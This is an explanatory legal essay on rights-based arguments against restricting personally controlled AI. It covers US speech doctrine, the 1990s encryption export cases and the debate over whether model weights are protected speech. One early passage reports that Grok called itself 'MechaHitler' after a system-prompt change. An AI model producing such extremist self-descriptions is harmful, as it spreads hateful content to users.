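# Rights-based arguments against restricting personally controlled AI systems

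## Personally controlled AI and the legal tests for restricting speech

Some people argue that a government violates individual rights when it limits which AI tools people may publish, obtain or run. They mainly invoke freedom of expression, freedom of association and cognitive liberty, a claimed right to self-determination over one's own mind. An AI model is software that has learned from data to produce text, images or computer code. A personally controlled AI system is a model, or an agent that uses one, that an individual runs or directs for their own ends.

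The debate is mostly about American constitutional law, because American courts have decided the most closely related cases. The First Amendment, which prohibits laws "abridging the freedom of speech", also leaves less room for exceptions than most other countries' free speech guarantees.

### Kinds of personal control

People have the most control over a model that runs on their own computer. This is possible when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way, under a licence that permits modification and commercial use. Once someone has downloaded the files, the developer cannot switch the model off remotely, and the user can retrain it or question it in private. But only people with a good deal of money can afford the chips that large-scale AI work requires, as Nobel,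 Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness*. Many who run "their own" model therefore rent a machine, and its owner can end the rental.

A hosted model stays on a company's servers. Users of Claude or ChatGPT send questions and get answers through a chat window or an interface for other programs (an API), but never hold the weights. The company can withdraw the model, as happened with two Claude models after a US export order in June 2026. It can also change the model's behaviour without telling anyone by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software adds to each user's request. Without any user asking for the change, xAI instructed its model Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler".

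An agent is a system that takes a goal and carries out the steps itself, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. The person who sets the goal directs the agent, but that control depends on continued access to the underlying model. An agent on a home computer that relies on a hosted model stops working when the provider closes the account.

### Weights, source code and object code

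Suppose a programmer wants to estimate the price of flats from their area. The source code, which people write and read, contains the line "price = a × area + b". A program called a compiler translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros that instructs the processor and that hardly anyone reads. To find a and b, the programmer writes training code, which goes through a thousand past sales and adjusts the two numbers until the estimates are close to the actual prices. The final values, say 4,000 and 30,000, are called the weights.

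A language model works the same way, but with billions of weights. In the flat example, 4,000 is clearly the price of an extra square metre, but a single weight in a language model seldom has a meaning that a person could state. Someone who receives only the source code has the formula without the numbers and would have to pay to train the model again, while someone who also has the weights has a working model. This distinction matters legally because the best-known American precedent, the encryption case *Bernstein*, concerned source code. Weights are unreadable, like object code, but unlike object code they are not translated from something a person wrote.

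### Where a government can intervene

A government can limit what people do with AI at five points, and the point it chooses determines who bears the burden.

| Point | Example of a rule | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer needs a licence to train a model above a certain size | The developer |
| Publishing weights | Nobody may post the weights of a model that failed a safety test | The publisher, who may be the developer or someone passing on a copy |
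| Access to a hosted model | The provider must turn away certain customers | The provider, and the reader who wanted the answers |
| Possession | Keeping a copy of a listed model is an offence | The owner of the copy |
| Use | Using any AI system to write malware is an offence | The user |

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study sympathetic to such controls, examines a licensing system that would operate at the first three points. Regulators have a reason to act early because, as Nobel and colleagues note, once weights are public the developer can neither patch the copies nor stop anyone from misusing them. A duty that appears to regulate developers can therefore amount to a ban on publishing. Nobel and colleagues read California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as such a ban because it would have imposed monitoring duties after release that no publisher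 of open weights could have met.

Which right applies also depends on whom the restriction burdens. A publisher can claim a right to speak, and a reader can claim a right to receive what others say. Free-speech law is harder to apply to an owner who runs a model alone and shows nobody the output, because there is no audience. That owner has more reason to appeal to privacy or cognitive liberty.

### Coverage and protection

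American courts separately consider whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all (coverage) and whether it defeats the particular restriction (protection). When two firms fix prices over the telephone, courts treat the call as an antitrust offence and not as speech, even though the firms use only words. Other activities are covered, but the government may still restrict them if its reasons are good enough.

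A court can uphold a restriction without deciding whether the First Amendment applies to it, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The statute made it unlawful to distribute or update the video app in the United States unless its operations there were free of Chinese control. It placed no duty on the app's users, and the Court doubted that a rule about corporate ownership directly regulates expression. The Court accepted that an effective ban would burden the expression of 170 million American users "in a non-trivial way", assumed that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the law. A ban on a hosted model would raise the same question, because the order would bind the company but its users would lose the tool.

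Some categories of speech, such as fraud, defamation, incitement and speech integral to a crime, have long had little or no protection. A law that restricts only these categories faces rational-basis review, which is very easy to pass.

### Content-based and content-neutral rules

For everything else, much depends on whether the rule is about what people say. A rule is content-based if it singles out speech by topic, message, function or purpose. It is also content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content, or adopted it out of disagreement with the message. In practice, a rule is more likely to be content-based if speakers could escape it by saying something different. TikTok could not have escaped the law that way, and the government's concern about China collecting users' data was unrelated to what the videos showed, so the Court treated the law as content-neutral.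 AI rules may be harder to classify. Mark and Scher think there is a real chance that a court would find mandatory safety tests content-based, because testers judge a language model by the text it produces.

A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court described this test as "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances". By the Court's count, the only law that had ever triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and survived was the ban on material support for foreign terrorist organisations. The Court upheld that ban in 2010, even against people who wanted to teach such groups to settle disputes peacefully. In doing so, it deferred to the executive's view of the facts on national security, and defenders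 of AI controls will probably ask for the same deference.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules. Such a rule must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

The choice of test often determines the outcome. *Paxton* concerned a Texas law that made pornographic websites check that their visitors were adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The appeals court required only a rational basis and let it stand. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, because it held that the burden on adults was incidental to keeping out minors, and upheld the law.

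### The O'Brien test

The classic test for rules about conduct that also affect expression comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft registration card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to persuade others to oppose the war. A 1965 amendment had made it a crime to destroy such cards knowingly. The Court would not accept that "an apparently limitless variety of conduct can be labeled 'speech'", but it assumed that O'Brien's act had enough of a message in it to bring in the First Amendment, and then took four steps:

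1. The government must have the constitutional power to make the rule. Congress may raise armies, and so may run a registration system with cards.
2. The rule must further an important or substantial interest. The card proved that a man had registered, carried the address of his draft board and reminded him to report changes.
3. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression. The amendment covered a card burned alone in a kitchen as much as one burned before a crowd.
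4. The limit on expression must be no greater than the interest requires. The amendment punished only the destruction or mutilation of cards, which was the very thing that frustrated the system.

O'Brien lost his case. The fourth step of the O'Brien test is less strict in practice than it sounds, because the U.S. Supreme Court now says plainly that intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to use the least restrictive means.

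*O'Brien* is also hard to reconcile with later law on motive. O'Brien argued that Congress had passed the amendment to silence protesters, and the Court answered that a bad purpose could not invalidate an otherwise constitutional statute. Yet under the newer definition, a rule counts as content-based if the government adopted it because it disliked the message. A challenger who suspects that a neutral-looking AI rule targets certain ideas will cite the newer cases, and the government will rely on *O'Brien* in response.

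Suppose a city bans all outdoor fires, and a protester burns a flag in a park. Under intermediate scrutiny, the city would easily win because fire safety is an important interest, the ban has nothing to do with flags, and the city need not show that a milder rule would have failed. Under strict scrutiny, the protester could point out that a flag can be burned in a steel drum on a windless day with a bucket of water beside it. The city would have to explain why a permit with those conditions was not enough, and it would probably lose. A court would not actually apply strict scrutiny to this ban, but it would if the city had banned only fires lit in protest.

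In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court used the fire example and limited how far governments can rely on the label "conduct". Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to practise conversion therapy on minors, and argued that it was regulating a treatment. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor, only talked to her clients. The Court held that a law which mostly governs conduct still faces demanding review when the state applies it to speech alone, and that Colorado had gone further by favouring one viewpoint over another. The standard for laws that affect speech only incidentally is less settled than in the textbook scheme. The Congressional Research Service (2025) finds that the Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny to them and sometimes something close to a rational-basis test.

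### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a rule that forbids publication in advance or requires official permission first. If a model's weights count as speech, requiring a licence to post them is a prior restraint, whereas prosecuting someone for harm that followed from posting them is punishment after the fact.

Mark and Scher distinguish outright prohibitions, such as a court order against a newspaper, from licensing systems. Courts presume that a prohibition is unconstitutional. The usual standard, from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, requires the government to show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A licensing system can survive if it has clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if the government carries the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher add that a content-neutral system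 can do without these safeguards, but this slightly overstates the 2002 decision they rely on, about permits for events in Chicago's parks. That decision dropped the strictest procedural demands but still required adequate standards and effective court review.

### Governments and companies

The First Amendment binds the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states, but not companies. Meta therefore violates no one's constitutional rights when its licence for the Llama models forbids certain uses and requires any firm with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The same is true of a provider whose hosted model refuses to write a satire. The provider may even have a First Amendment claim against a law that forced it to lift such limits, since courts protect editorial choices about what to present, though it is debatable whether a model's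 refusals count as editorial choices.

The law treats the company's decision differently when officials force the company to make it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A user who loses access to a model therefore needs to know whether the provider acted freely or was coerced.

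### The proportionality test in human-rights law

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, adds the freedom to seek them, through any medium a person chooses. Under either treaty, a restriction must have a clear basis in law and pursue a listed aim, such as national security, public health or the rights of others. It must also be necessary, which requires proportionality. The measure must suit its aim, and its harm to expression must not outweigh what it achieves. The UN Human Rights Committee also requires the least intrusive means that would work, while the European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities more latitude.

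Content-based rules face no separate, nearly fatal test, so a government has a better chance of defending one than it would in an American court. But a neutral rule is scrutinized more closely than *O'Brien* requires, because a judge must weigh the harm to expression against the benefit. A restriction can also fail at the first step, as in *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), where the European Court sided with YouTube users because Turkish law gave the courts no power to block the entire site. The European Court does not presume that prior restraints are unlawful, though it examines them with particular care. It has also held that states must sometimes protect expression against private parties.

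The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a declaration that its main articles are not self-executing, so litigants cannot enforce Article 19 in American courts unless Congress passes a law giving it effect.

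## The encryption export cases and the claim that code is speech

People who argue for a right to publish AI models rely heavily on American cases about encryption software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a programmer can write out the method in source code and send it to a colleague. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to send such code abroad, and three people who wanted to do so without one went to court. The plaintiffs' supporters later summed up the results as "code is speech", but the courts decided something narrower, and the best-known opinion has no legal force today.

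### How the export rules treated encryption

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president list military goods that nobody may export without a licence. The State Department administered this Munitions List under rules known as ITAR. Tanks, body armour and military radar were on it, and so was software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality". The list left out some mass-market programs and the encryption in cash machines. American intelligence agencies intercept foreign communications, and officials feared that strong ciphers would make those messages unreadable.

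The definition of an export was broad. *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, 1996) says it included sending a listed item out of the country in any manner and disclosing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States. Lawyers now call such a disclosure a deemed export. Information in the public domain was exempt, as were the general principles that universities teach. But those exemptions applied to explanations, and the State Department treated encryption software as a weapon in its own right, so a programmer could not escape the rules by publishing the program.

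Anyone unsure whether an item was on the list could ask the State Department for a ruling. If it was, they had to register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented one of the challengers. The licensing office had no deadline and no fixed criteria, and the statute barred courts from reviewing what the department put on the list.

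In November 1996 President Clinton moved control over exports of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters still needed a licence. Under the new rules, posting source code on the internet counted as an export if foreigners could reach it. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with "national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no time limit. Applicants could appeal a decision within the department but not in court. Printed source code was exempt, although the department reserved the right to control pages that a scanner could easily read.

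### *Karn*: the book and the disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said he did not. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same source code, and the department classed the disk as a defence article. He appealed twice within the department, which confirmed in a final letter (State Department, 1995) that the disk belonged on the Munitions List. Karn then sued.

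In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Charles Richey, a federal trial judge in Washington, ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred him from reviewing the classification of Karn's disk, which left only Karn's constitutional claims. Richey assumed that the First Amendment covers source code and the comments that programmers add for human readers. He found the export rule content-neutral because the government was worried about foreign intelligence targets encrypting their messages and had shown no interest in suppressing what the disk expressed. He therefore applied the *O'Brien* test and held that the rule passed.

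Karn's best argument was that the control achieved very little. The ciphers were already available abroad, in the book and on the internet, and he suggested that the National Security Agency could break some of them anyway. Richey declined to weigh this argument, writing that "The Court will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision." He added that without the control, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify almost any export control.

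Richey also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn had conceded that typing or scanning the printed code takes more time and effort. A foreign intelligence service could presumably still do that, but Richey considered the difference under due process, which requires only a reasonable fit between the government's rule and its purpose. On the free-speech claim, the exemption for print probably helped the government, since Karn could not point to anything that stopped him from spreading the same information by other means.

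The rules changed while Karn was appealing, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back. Karn's law firm, Venable, was still pressing the First Amendment claim before the trial court a year later (Venable 1998). Richey's opinion is one trial judge's view of rules that no longer exist, and no other court has to follow it. In a dispute over AI exports, a government would want a judge to defer to the president on security matters, as Richey did.

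### *Bernstein* in the trial court

Daniel Bernstein devised a cipher called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. He built it from a hash function, a procedure that turns a text into a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original. He described the cipher in an academic paper and two short programs, and in June 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish them.

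The department replied that the programs needed a licence. To find out whether the paper needed one too, Bernstein submitted five items separately in July 1993, including the paper and some instructions in plain English. That October the department told him that all five were defence articles, which gave Bernstein, then a student, good reason to think that he needed an arms licence to publish a mathematics paper. In June 1995, twenty months later and four months after he had sued, officials explained that they had meant only the programs and that the paper was free of controls.

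Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech, finding "no meaningful difference" between a high-level programming language and German or French (quoted in Brockmeier, 2003, *Bernstein wins, sort of*). She also suggested that object code was a protected language because it still contained the text of the source program. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) regards the extension to object code as a mistake.

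In December 1996 Patel held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. She relied on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship. The department's system had none of the safeguards that *Freedman* required of licensing systems: a quick decision, prompt court review, and a requirement that the censor go to court to justify a ban.

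Bernstein had also argued for a right to speak confidentially, which would have protected encryption as a tool. The judge declined to decide that question and protected Snuffle because it was speech, regardless of what it enabled people to do. She also noted that the stronger a cipher is, the better it is as science and the more reason the government has to control it. The same applies to a good deal of AI research, so a rule aimed at the most powerful programs will also restrict the most interesting publications.

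The Commerce Department had taken over encryption export controls just before this ruling, so Bernstein had to challenge its rules as well, and he won again in August 1997. This time Patel addressed the exemption for print, which Richey had thought rational, and found that it "makes little or no sense and is untenable", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. She ordered the government to stop enforcing the rules against Bernstein's work, but the order was put on hold during the government's appeal.

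### The Ninth Circuit panel

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind trial courts in California and other western states, upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* is Fletcher (1999).

Bernstein had brought a facial challenge, which attacked the licensing rules as a whole and not just their application to him, so he had to show that officials had wide discretion and that the rules were closely connected to expression. The discretion was easy to show. Betty Fletcher considered a standard as loose as "national security and foreign policy interests" hardly a constraint.

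The connection to expression depended on how cryptographers used source code, and Bernstein had submitted statements from many of them. Source code specifies a cipher exactly, which English prose is too vague to do, and a colleague can compile the code and test whether the cipher is secure. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations or economists use graphs.

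The government hardly disputed that. It argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine without telling anybody anything, and that the rules were aimed only at this function. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it, and that programmers also write it for people to read. More importantly, she said the government's argument implied that "even one drop" of function cancels the protection of everything else. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and the government could then require licenses for speech on the ground that the speech was only controlling machines. This second answer has become stronger since 1999 because people now direct AI agents in ordinary English.

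The government also compared its rules to a building permit law, which nobody may challenge as censorship just because a newspaper sometimes needs a permit for a new printing plant. Fletcher replied that the encryption rules routinely subjected scientific expression to official review. There was already evidence of self-censorship. Software vendors had told the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, that they avoided criticizing the licensing process because they depended on the officials who ran it. Since the rules also lacked the *Freedman* safeguards, they were an unlawful prior restraint.

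Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive, and she did not decide whether the rules were content-based. As Krause (2026) notes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, she also took no position on object code, because the evidence did not deal with its expressive uses. The remedy was wider than the reasoning, though. The judges left Patel's order in place because they could not separate the rules on source code from the rest without redrafting the regulations.

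Judge Myron Bright cast the second vote with some reluctance. He agreed that programmers use source code to communicate with each other, but he also agreed with the dissent that source code controls computers and "in that regard does not command protection under the First Amendment". He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson called source code a tool for building an encryption machine. He said most people who obtain it want it to keep their messages secret, not to read. He regarded the rules as a general law about conduct because they applied to encryption hardware as well as software and did not cover printed articles. He would have sent the case back so that Bernstein could argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to his own academic work. All three judges accepted that scholars can use source code to express ideas, but they disagreed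 about whether this entitled Bernstein to have the whole licensing system struck down.

### How *Bernstein* ended

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the panel's opinion, the Ninth Circuit voted to have a larger group of its judges rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Its order withdrew the panel's opinion (Hug, 1999).

Accounts differ on what happened next. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein and let him post Snuffle. Krause writes that the rehearing became moot. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that the Ninth Circuit returned the case to Patel and that Bernstein eventually lost.

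Bernstein's *Documents in chronological order*, a dated list of the filings, is the most detailed record and lists no settlement. The Commerce Department revised its rules in January 2000. On 26 January the Ninth Circuit cancelled the rehearing, and in March both sides recommended sending the case back to the trial court, which the judges did on 11 April. Bernstein thought the revised rules were still too burdensome and filed a new complaint against them in January 2002.

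At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer, Tony Coppolino, said that officials did not want researchers at conferences to email them "every time they change something in an algorithm". He gave similar assurances about book publishers. Patel relied on these assurances when she dismissed the case in 2003 for lack of standing, meaning that Bernstein could not show that the rules threatened him personally. (The Clearinghouse dates her ruling to 8 July and Brockmeier to 28 July, with a further dismissal in October.) She did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional, and she told Bernstein he could return if the government ever made a concrete threat. In a press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) promised that if that happened, "I'll be back."

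The rehearing never happened because of mootness, and Bernstein lost in 2003 for lack of standing. The government's assurances gave him much of what a settlement might have, but they left no agreement that others could rely on. The Clearinghouse lists the government as the winner and the relief granted as "None".

### *Junger*

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show students and others how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export his textbook but required a licence for the programs. In 1998 James Gwin, a federal trial judge in Ohio, ruled against him. In Gwin's view, people overwhelmingly export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

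The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 2000. As Krause recounts, it held that source code is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming. Programmers communicate through code as musicians do through scores, even though most people can read neither. Fletcher had examined how cryptographers actually used their programs, but the Sixth Circuit found it enough that source code could be used expressively. This made its holding much broader and easier to attack. The law professor Orin Kerr objected that, by this reasoning, a padlock is speech about how padlocks work.

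The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment applied to Junger's programs, and that courts should then consider what a program does when deciding, under intermediate scrutiny, whether a restriction is justified. It returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether either the old export rules or the revised ones would pass that test, so Junger had not won the right to post his programs.

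### *Vartuli* and *Corley*

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, instead asked whom the programmer is communicating with. This approach began with *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a case about software that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers told customers to follow the signals mechanically. The court held that an instruction that works as a trigger, without engaging anyone's mind or will, is not speech.

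*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) developed this into a general scheme based on who or what receives the communication. A program that calculates income tax, for example, gives the processor instructions, such as multiplying one number by another. The Second Circuit held that communication with a computer is never protected. The program also displays a message telling the user how much tax is due. That kind of communication may be protected, but only if it gives the user something to think about or decide, and prompting a click to start the program is not enough. Another programmer may also read the code to see how the calculation works, and that communication is protected.

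Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS, which removes the encryption that film studios put on DVDs. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing tools for getting around such locks. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment covered DeCSS, as both source code and object code, because programmers could learn from it. Rozenshtein writes that courts have avoided repeating Patel's view of object code, but *Corley* came close to it for code that programmers exchange.

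Corley still lost because the judges distinguished the information DeCSS conveyed to programmers from its ability to decrypt DVDs, and found that the statute regulated only that ability, which is not speech. The statute would have applied equally to a program that no human could read. The judges therefore held that it was content-neutral and that its burden on programmers' discussions was incidental, and they upheld the ban on posting the program under intermediate scrutiny.

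This is compatible with Fletcher's remark about one drop of function, since she held that a useful program can still be speech and the *Corley* court agreed. But if a government can regulate a program because of what it does, First Amendment coverage gives little protection to a publisher whose program does something the government has a good reason to prevent. A regulator who wants to stop a model capable of cyberattacks from being posted online would cite *Corley* before any of the export cases.

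### Why the government relaxed the controls

EFF has credited *Bernstein* with changing the export rules and opening the way for international e-commerce. The dates support part of this claim. After the panel's decision, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the ruling, if it stood, would force the administration and Congress to revisit their whole approach. The White House announced a relaxation that September and issued the new rules in January 2000, before the larger group of judges could hear the case. The Sixth Circuit decided *Junger* after the rules had changed, so that ruling cannot have caused the change.

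The form of the relaxation also suggests that the lawsuits mattered. A June 2002 rule let people export publicly available encryption source code once they had notified the Commerce Department. Bernstein and Junger had been fighting for almost exactly that, whereas a company that kept its source code secret gained nothing from the rule. Brockmeier's 2003 article warned that open-source developers still faced licensing requirements and prison terms, but a reader commented that this was out of date.

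But the government was far from beaten in court. It had won before Judges Richey and Gwin, and the Ninth Circuit had just withdrawn the ruling that was the government's worst defeat. The 2002 rule also freed object code compiled from public source code, though no surviving export decision required this.

Commercial pressure for looser export rules was older and broader than the lawsuits. Any company that wanted to sell secure software abroad had a reason to lobby. The Munitions List already had exceptions for banks and mass-market software when Bernstein first wrote to the State Department. Industry representatives told the National Research Council that slow and unpredictable licensing was holding back their products, and the council reported this in 1996, the year Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department.

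The availability of good encryption abroad strengthened the companies' case. If foreign customers could get it elsewhere, the controls cost American firms sales and protected few secrets. Foreign availability was not enough by itself, since Karn had pointed it out in 1995 and the government defended its controls for years afterwards. The court records contain dates but not motives, so any ranking of the causes is partly guesswork. Most likely, commercial interests, helped by foreign competition, made relaxing the controls attractive, while the litigation affected the timing and secured special treatment for public source code.

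### Which precedents survive

| Decision | Outcome | Legal force now |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, trial court, 1996 | The government won; the judge assumed that source code was covered | Binds no other court |
| *Bernstein*, trial court, 1996 and 1997 | Licensing was an unlawful prior restraint | Binds no other court |
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit panel, 1999 | Licensing was an unlawful prior restraint | Withdrawn |
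| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Source code is covered; intermediate scrutiny applies | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| *Vartuli*, Second Circuit, 2000 | Code that works only as a trigger is not covered | Binding in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |
| *Corley*, Second Circuit, 2001 | Code shared between programmers is covered; the ban was upheld | Binding in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |

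No binding decision from these cases holds that the encryption controls were unconstitutional. The appeals court decisions that still stand agree that the First Amendment can cover code and that intermediate scrutiny applies to a rule aimed at what the code does. Only one appeals court went on to apply that test, and the government's side won. The Supreme Court has not decided any of these cases. Lawyers can still quote the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion for its reasoning, as judges do. Judge Krause found it "illuminating" in 2026, although the Third Circuit then held that First Amendment coverage depends on how people use the particular code to express something.

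### Why encryption was a favourable case

Bernstein's programs were short, and a person had written every line for other people to read. Fletcher's opinion depends on this. She distinguished source code from object code because programmers can read and discuss source code, and working cryptographers had given statements showing that they did. Someone who wanted to publish something unreadable would need a different argument, or evidence that specialists learn from it in some other way.

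It also helped that Bernstein and Junger were academics. Bernstein wanted colleagues to review his cipher and Junger wanted to teach, so the government could hardly deny that they had something to communicate. Richey, by contrast, introduced Karn as a man trying to export a disk "for profit". Commercial motives do not remove First Amendment protection, but a judge who sees the plaintiff as a seller is more likely to think of his code as a product than as scholarship.

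The licensing system in *Bernstein* was also easy to challenge. The panel objected that officials could refuse a license for almost any reason, delay indefinitely and never answer to a court. It did not decide whether the government could forbid the export of strong encryption under a clear statute, or license it with firm criteria, short deadlines and a right to go before a judge. The ban in *Corley*, a general statute that the studios had to enforce by suing, survived. A legislature drafting controls on AI models today can use the *Bernstein* opinion to avoid the flaws the panel identified.

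Finally, encryption protects people. Fletcher ended by discussing intercepted email and monitored mobile phones, and suggested that controls on encryption might infringe the right to speak anonymously and the privacy of everyone who could have used it. None of this was part of her holding, and Patel had refused to base anything on it. But these concerns made a ruling for Bernstein look like a benefit to the public. The program in *Corley* unlocked other people's films, and the judges had no such reason to sympathize with it. An AI model can be used both to protect a computer system and to break into one, so each side in a dispute over a model will be able to emphasize the use that supports its case.

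## Whether publishing model weights is protected speech

No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights. Lawyers on both sides argue from the encryption cases, but the plaintiffs in those cases, Bernstein and Junger, wanted to publish source code that other programmers could read. Nobody writes a model's weights line by line or can read them as a programmer reads source code.

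In early 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments for a report President Biden had ordered on AI models whose weights anyone can download. Press reports suggested that the department was also considering export controls on AI models. Several groups responded with the arguments that Bernstein and Junger had used against the encryption rules.

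### The case for protection

In *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter to the commerce secretary, 23 organisations and 24 academics warned that broad controls on weights "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The signatories included EFF, Mozilla and Bruce Schneier, whose cryptography textbook Philip Karn had tried to export on a disk. They put their legal argument in a footnote citing *Bernstein* and *Junger*, and said only that courts "may find" such controls unconstitutional.

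The letter's remarks about research practice help the legal case more than the footnote does. A researcher who has the weights can retrain the model, examine its internal workings and attack it in ways that a chat window does not allow, and other researchers can repeat the experiments. For people who study models, publishing weights is part of reporting results, much as posting Snuffle was for Bernstein.

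The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group that helped to organise the letter, filed its own comment. CDT (2024) conceded that people cannot understand weights directly and compared them to a complex database that maps the connections between billions of word fragments. But it called weights "arguably more expressive than encryption software code", because they reflect the human language or images in the training data and anyone who runs them with suitable software can get explanations, stories or pictures.

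CDT's argument depends mostly on the model's output, which the publisher of the weights did not compose and will usually never see. The argument therefore supports a user's right to receive speech better than a publisher's right to speak. CDT also overstates its best precedent, *Junger*, by reporting that the government failed to justify its export rules. The Sixth Circuit sent that question back to the trial court.

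The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, accepts that weights carry information to a computer but argues that they are still speech (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024, *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*). It relies on Judge Patel's first *Bernstein* opinion, which compared object code to the roll of a player piano, a strip of punched paper that makes the piano play without a pianist. Patel considered the music on the roll "no less protected for being wholly functional". She also pointed out that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are speech even though they are functional.

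In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, Judge Patel compared object code to a player piano roll, but the comparison is weaker for weights. A piano roll always plays the tune somebody composed, whereas weights hold no fixed text, and the same file can help one user write a sonnet and another write a program that deletes files. Patel's opinion also binds no other court, and the Second Circuit said in *Corley* that communication with a computer is never protected.

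Chilson and Whitehair have a better argument about rules that dictate how a model must behave. They say that if a government made developers train models to answer certain questions in ways it preferred, a court should treat the rule as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. A court could agree even if it considered the weights themselves only a tool.

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, makes the most ambitious claim. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he regards a language model's weights as "a species of pure speech" because they encode a huge body of human writing. He distinguishes an AI system's model, which is data, from its algorithms, which are instructions. He would let governments regulate the algorithms under the *O'Brien* test, as courts have done with instructions for making drugs or evading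 taxes. He does not make the pure speech claim for models of protein folding or the game of Go, which he assumes would get the same protection as other scientific data.

Paradis adds that developers exercise editorial judgment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive activity, referring to social media companies that use algorithms to sort it. Developers similarly decide what goes into a model and how much each source counts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Chinese officials audit models' training data and answers, which suggests to Paradis that they too see models as conveying ideas.

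Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by comparing them to other encoded speech. A song on a compact disc is a pattern of tiny pits, and a digital photograph is a list of numbers. Both need a machine to decode them, and the First Amendment still covers them. He asks at what point encoding speech into a model is supposed to remove its protection.

One possible objection to comparing model weights with a recording is that a disc player recovers the song, whereas nobody can generally recover the training text from the weights. Paradis admits that models abstract from their data far more than a compressed recording does, but he knows of no doctrine that makes this difference decisive. His reasoning would also cover many other things, though. A spam filter, for example, is a statistical summary of what people wrote, and its makers chose the examples, yet few people would call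 it an anthology of emails.

Paradis also assumes too quickly that limits on "pure speech" must pass strict scrutiny. He compares limits on a model's size to limits on an image's resolution or the tone of a piece of music. The First Amendment fully covers music, but in 1989 the Supreme Court applied the easier test for content-neutral rules when it upheld New York City's control of the volume at concerts in Central Park. A limit based on a model's size or computing power might be judged by the same test. Paradis himself accepts that some security laws have survived strict scrutiny.

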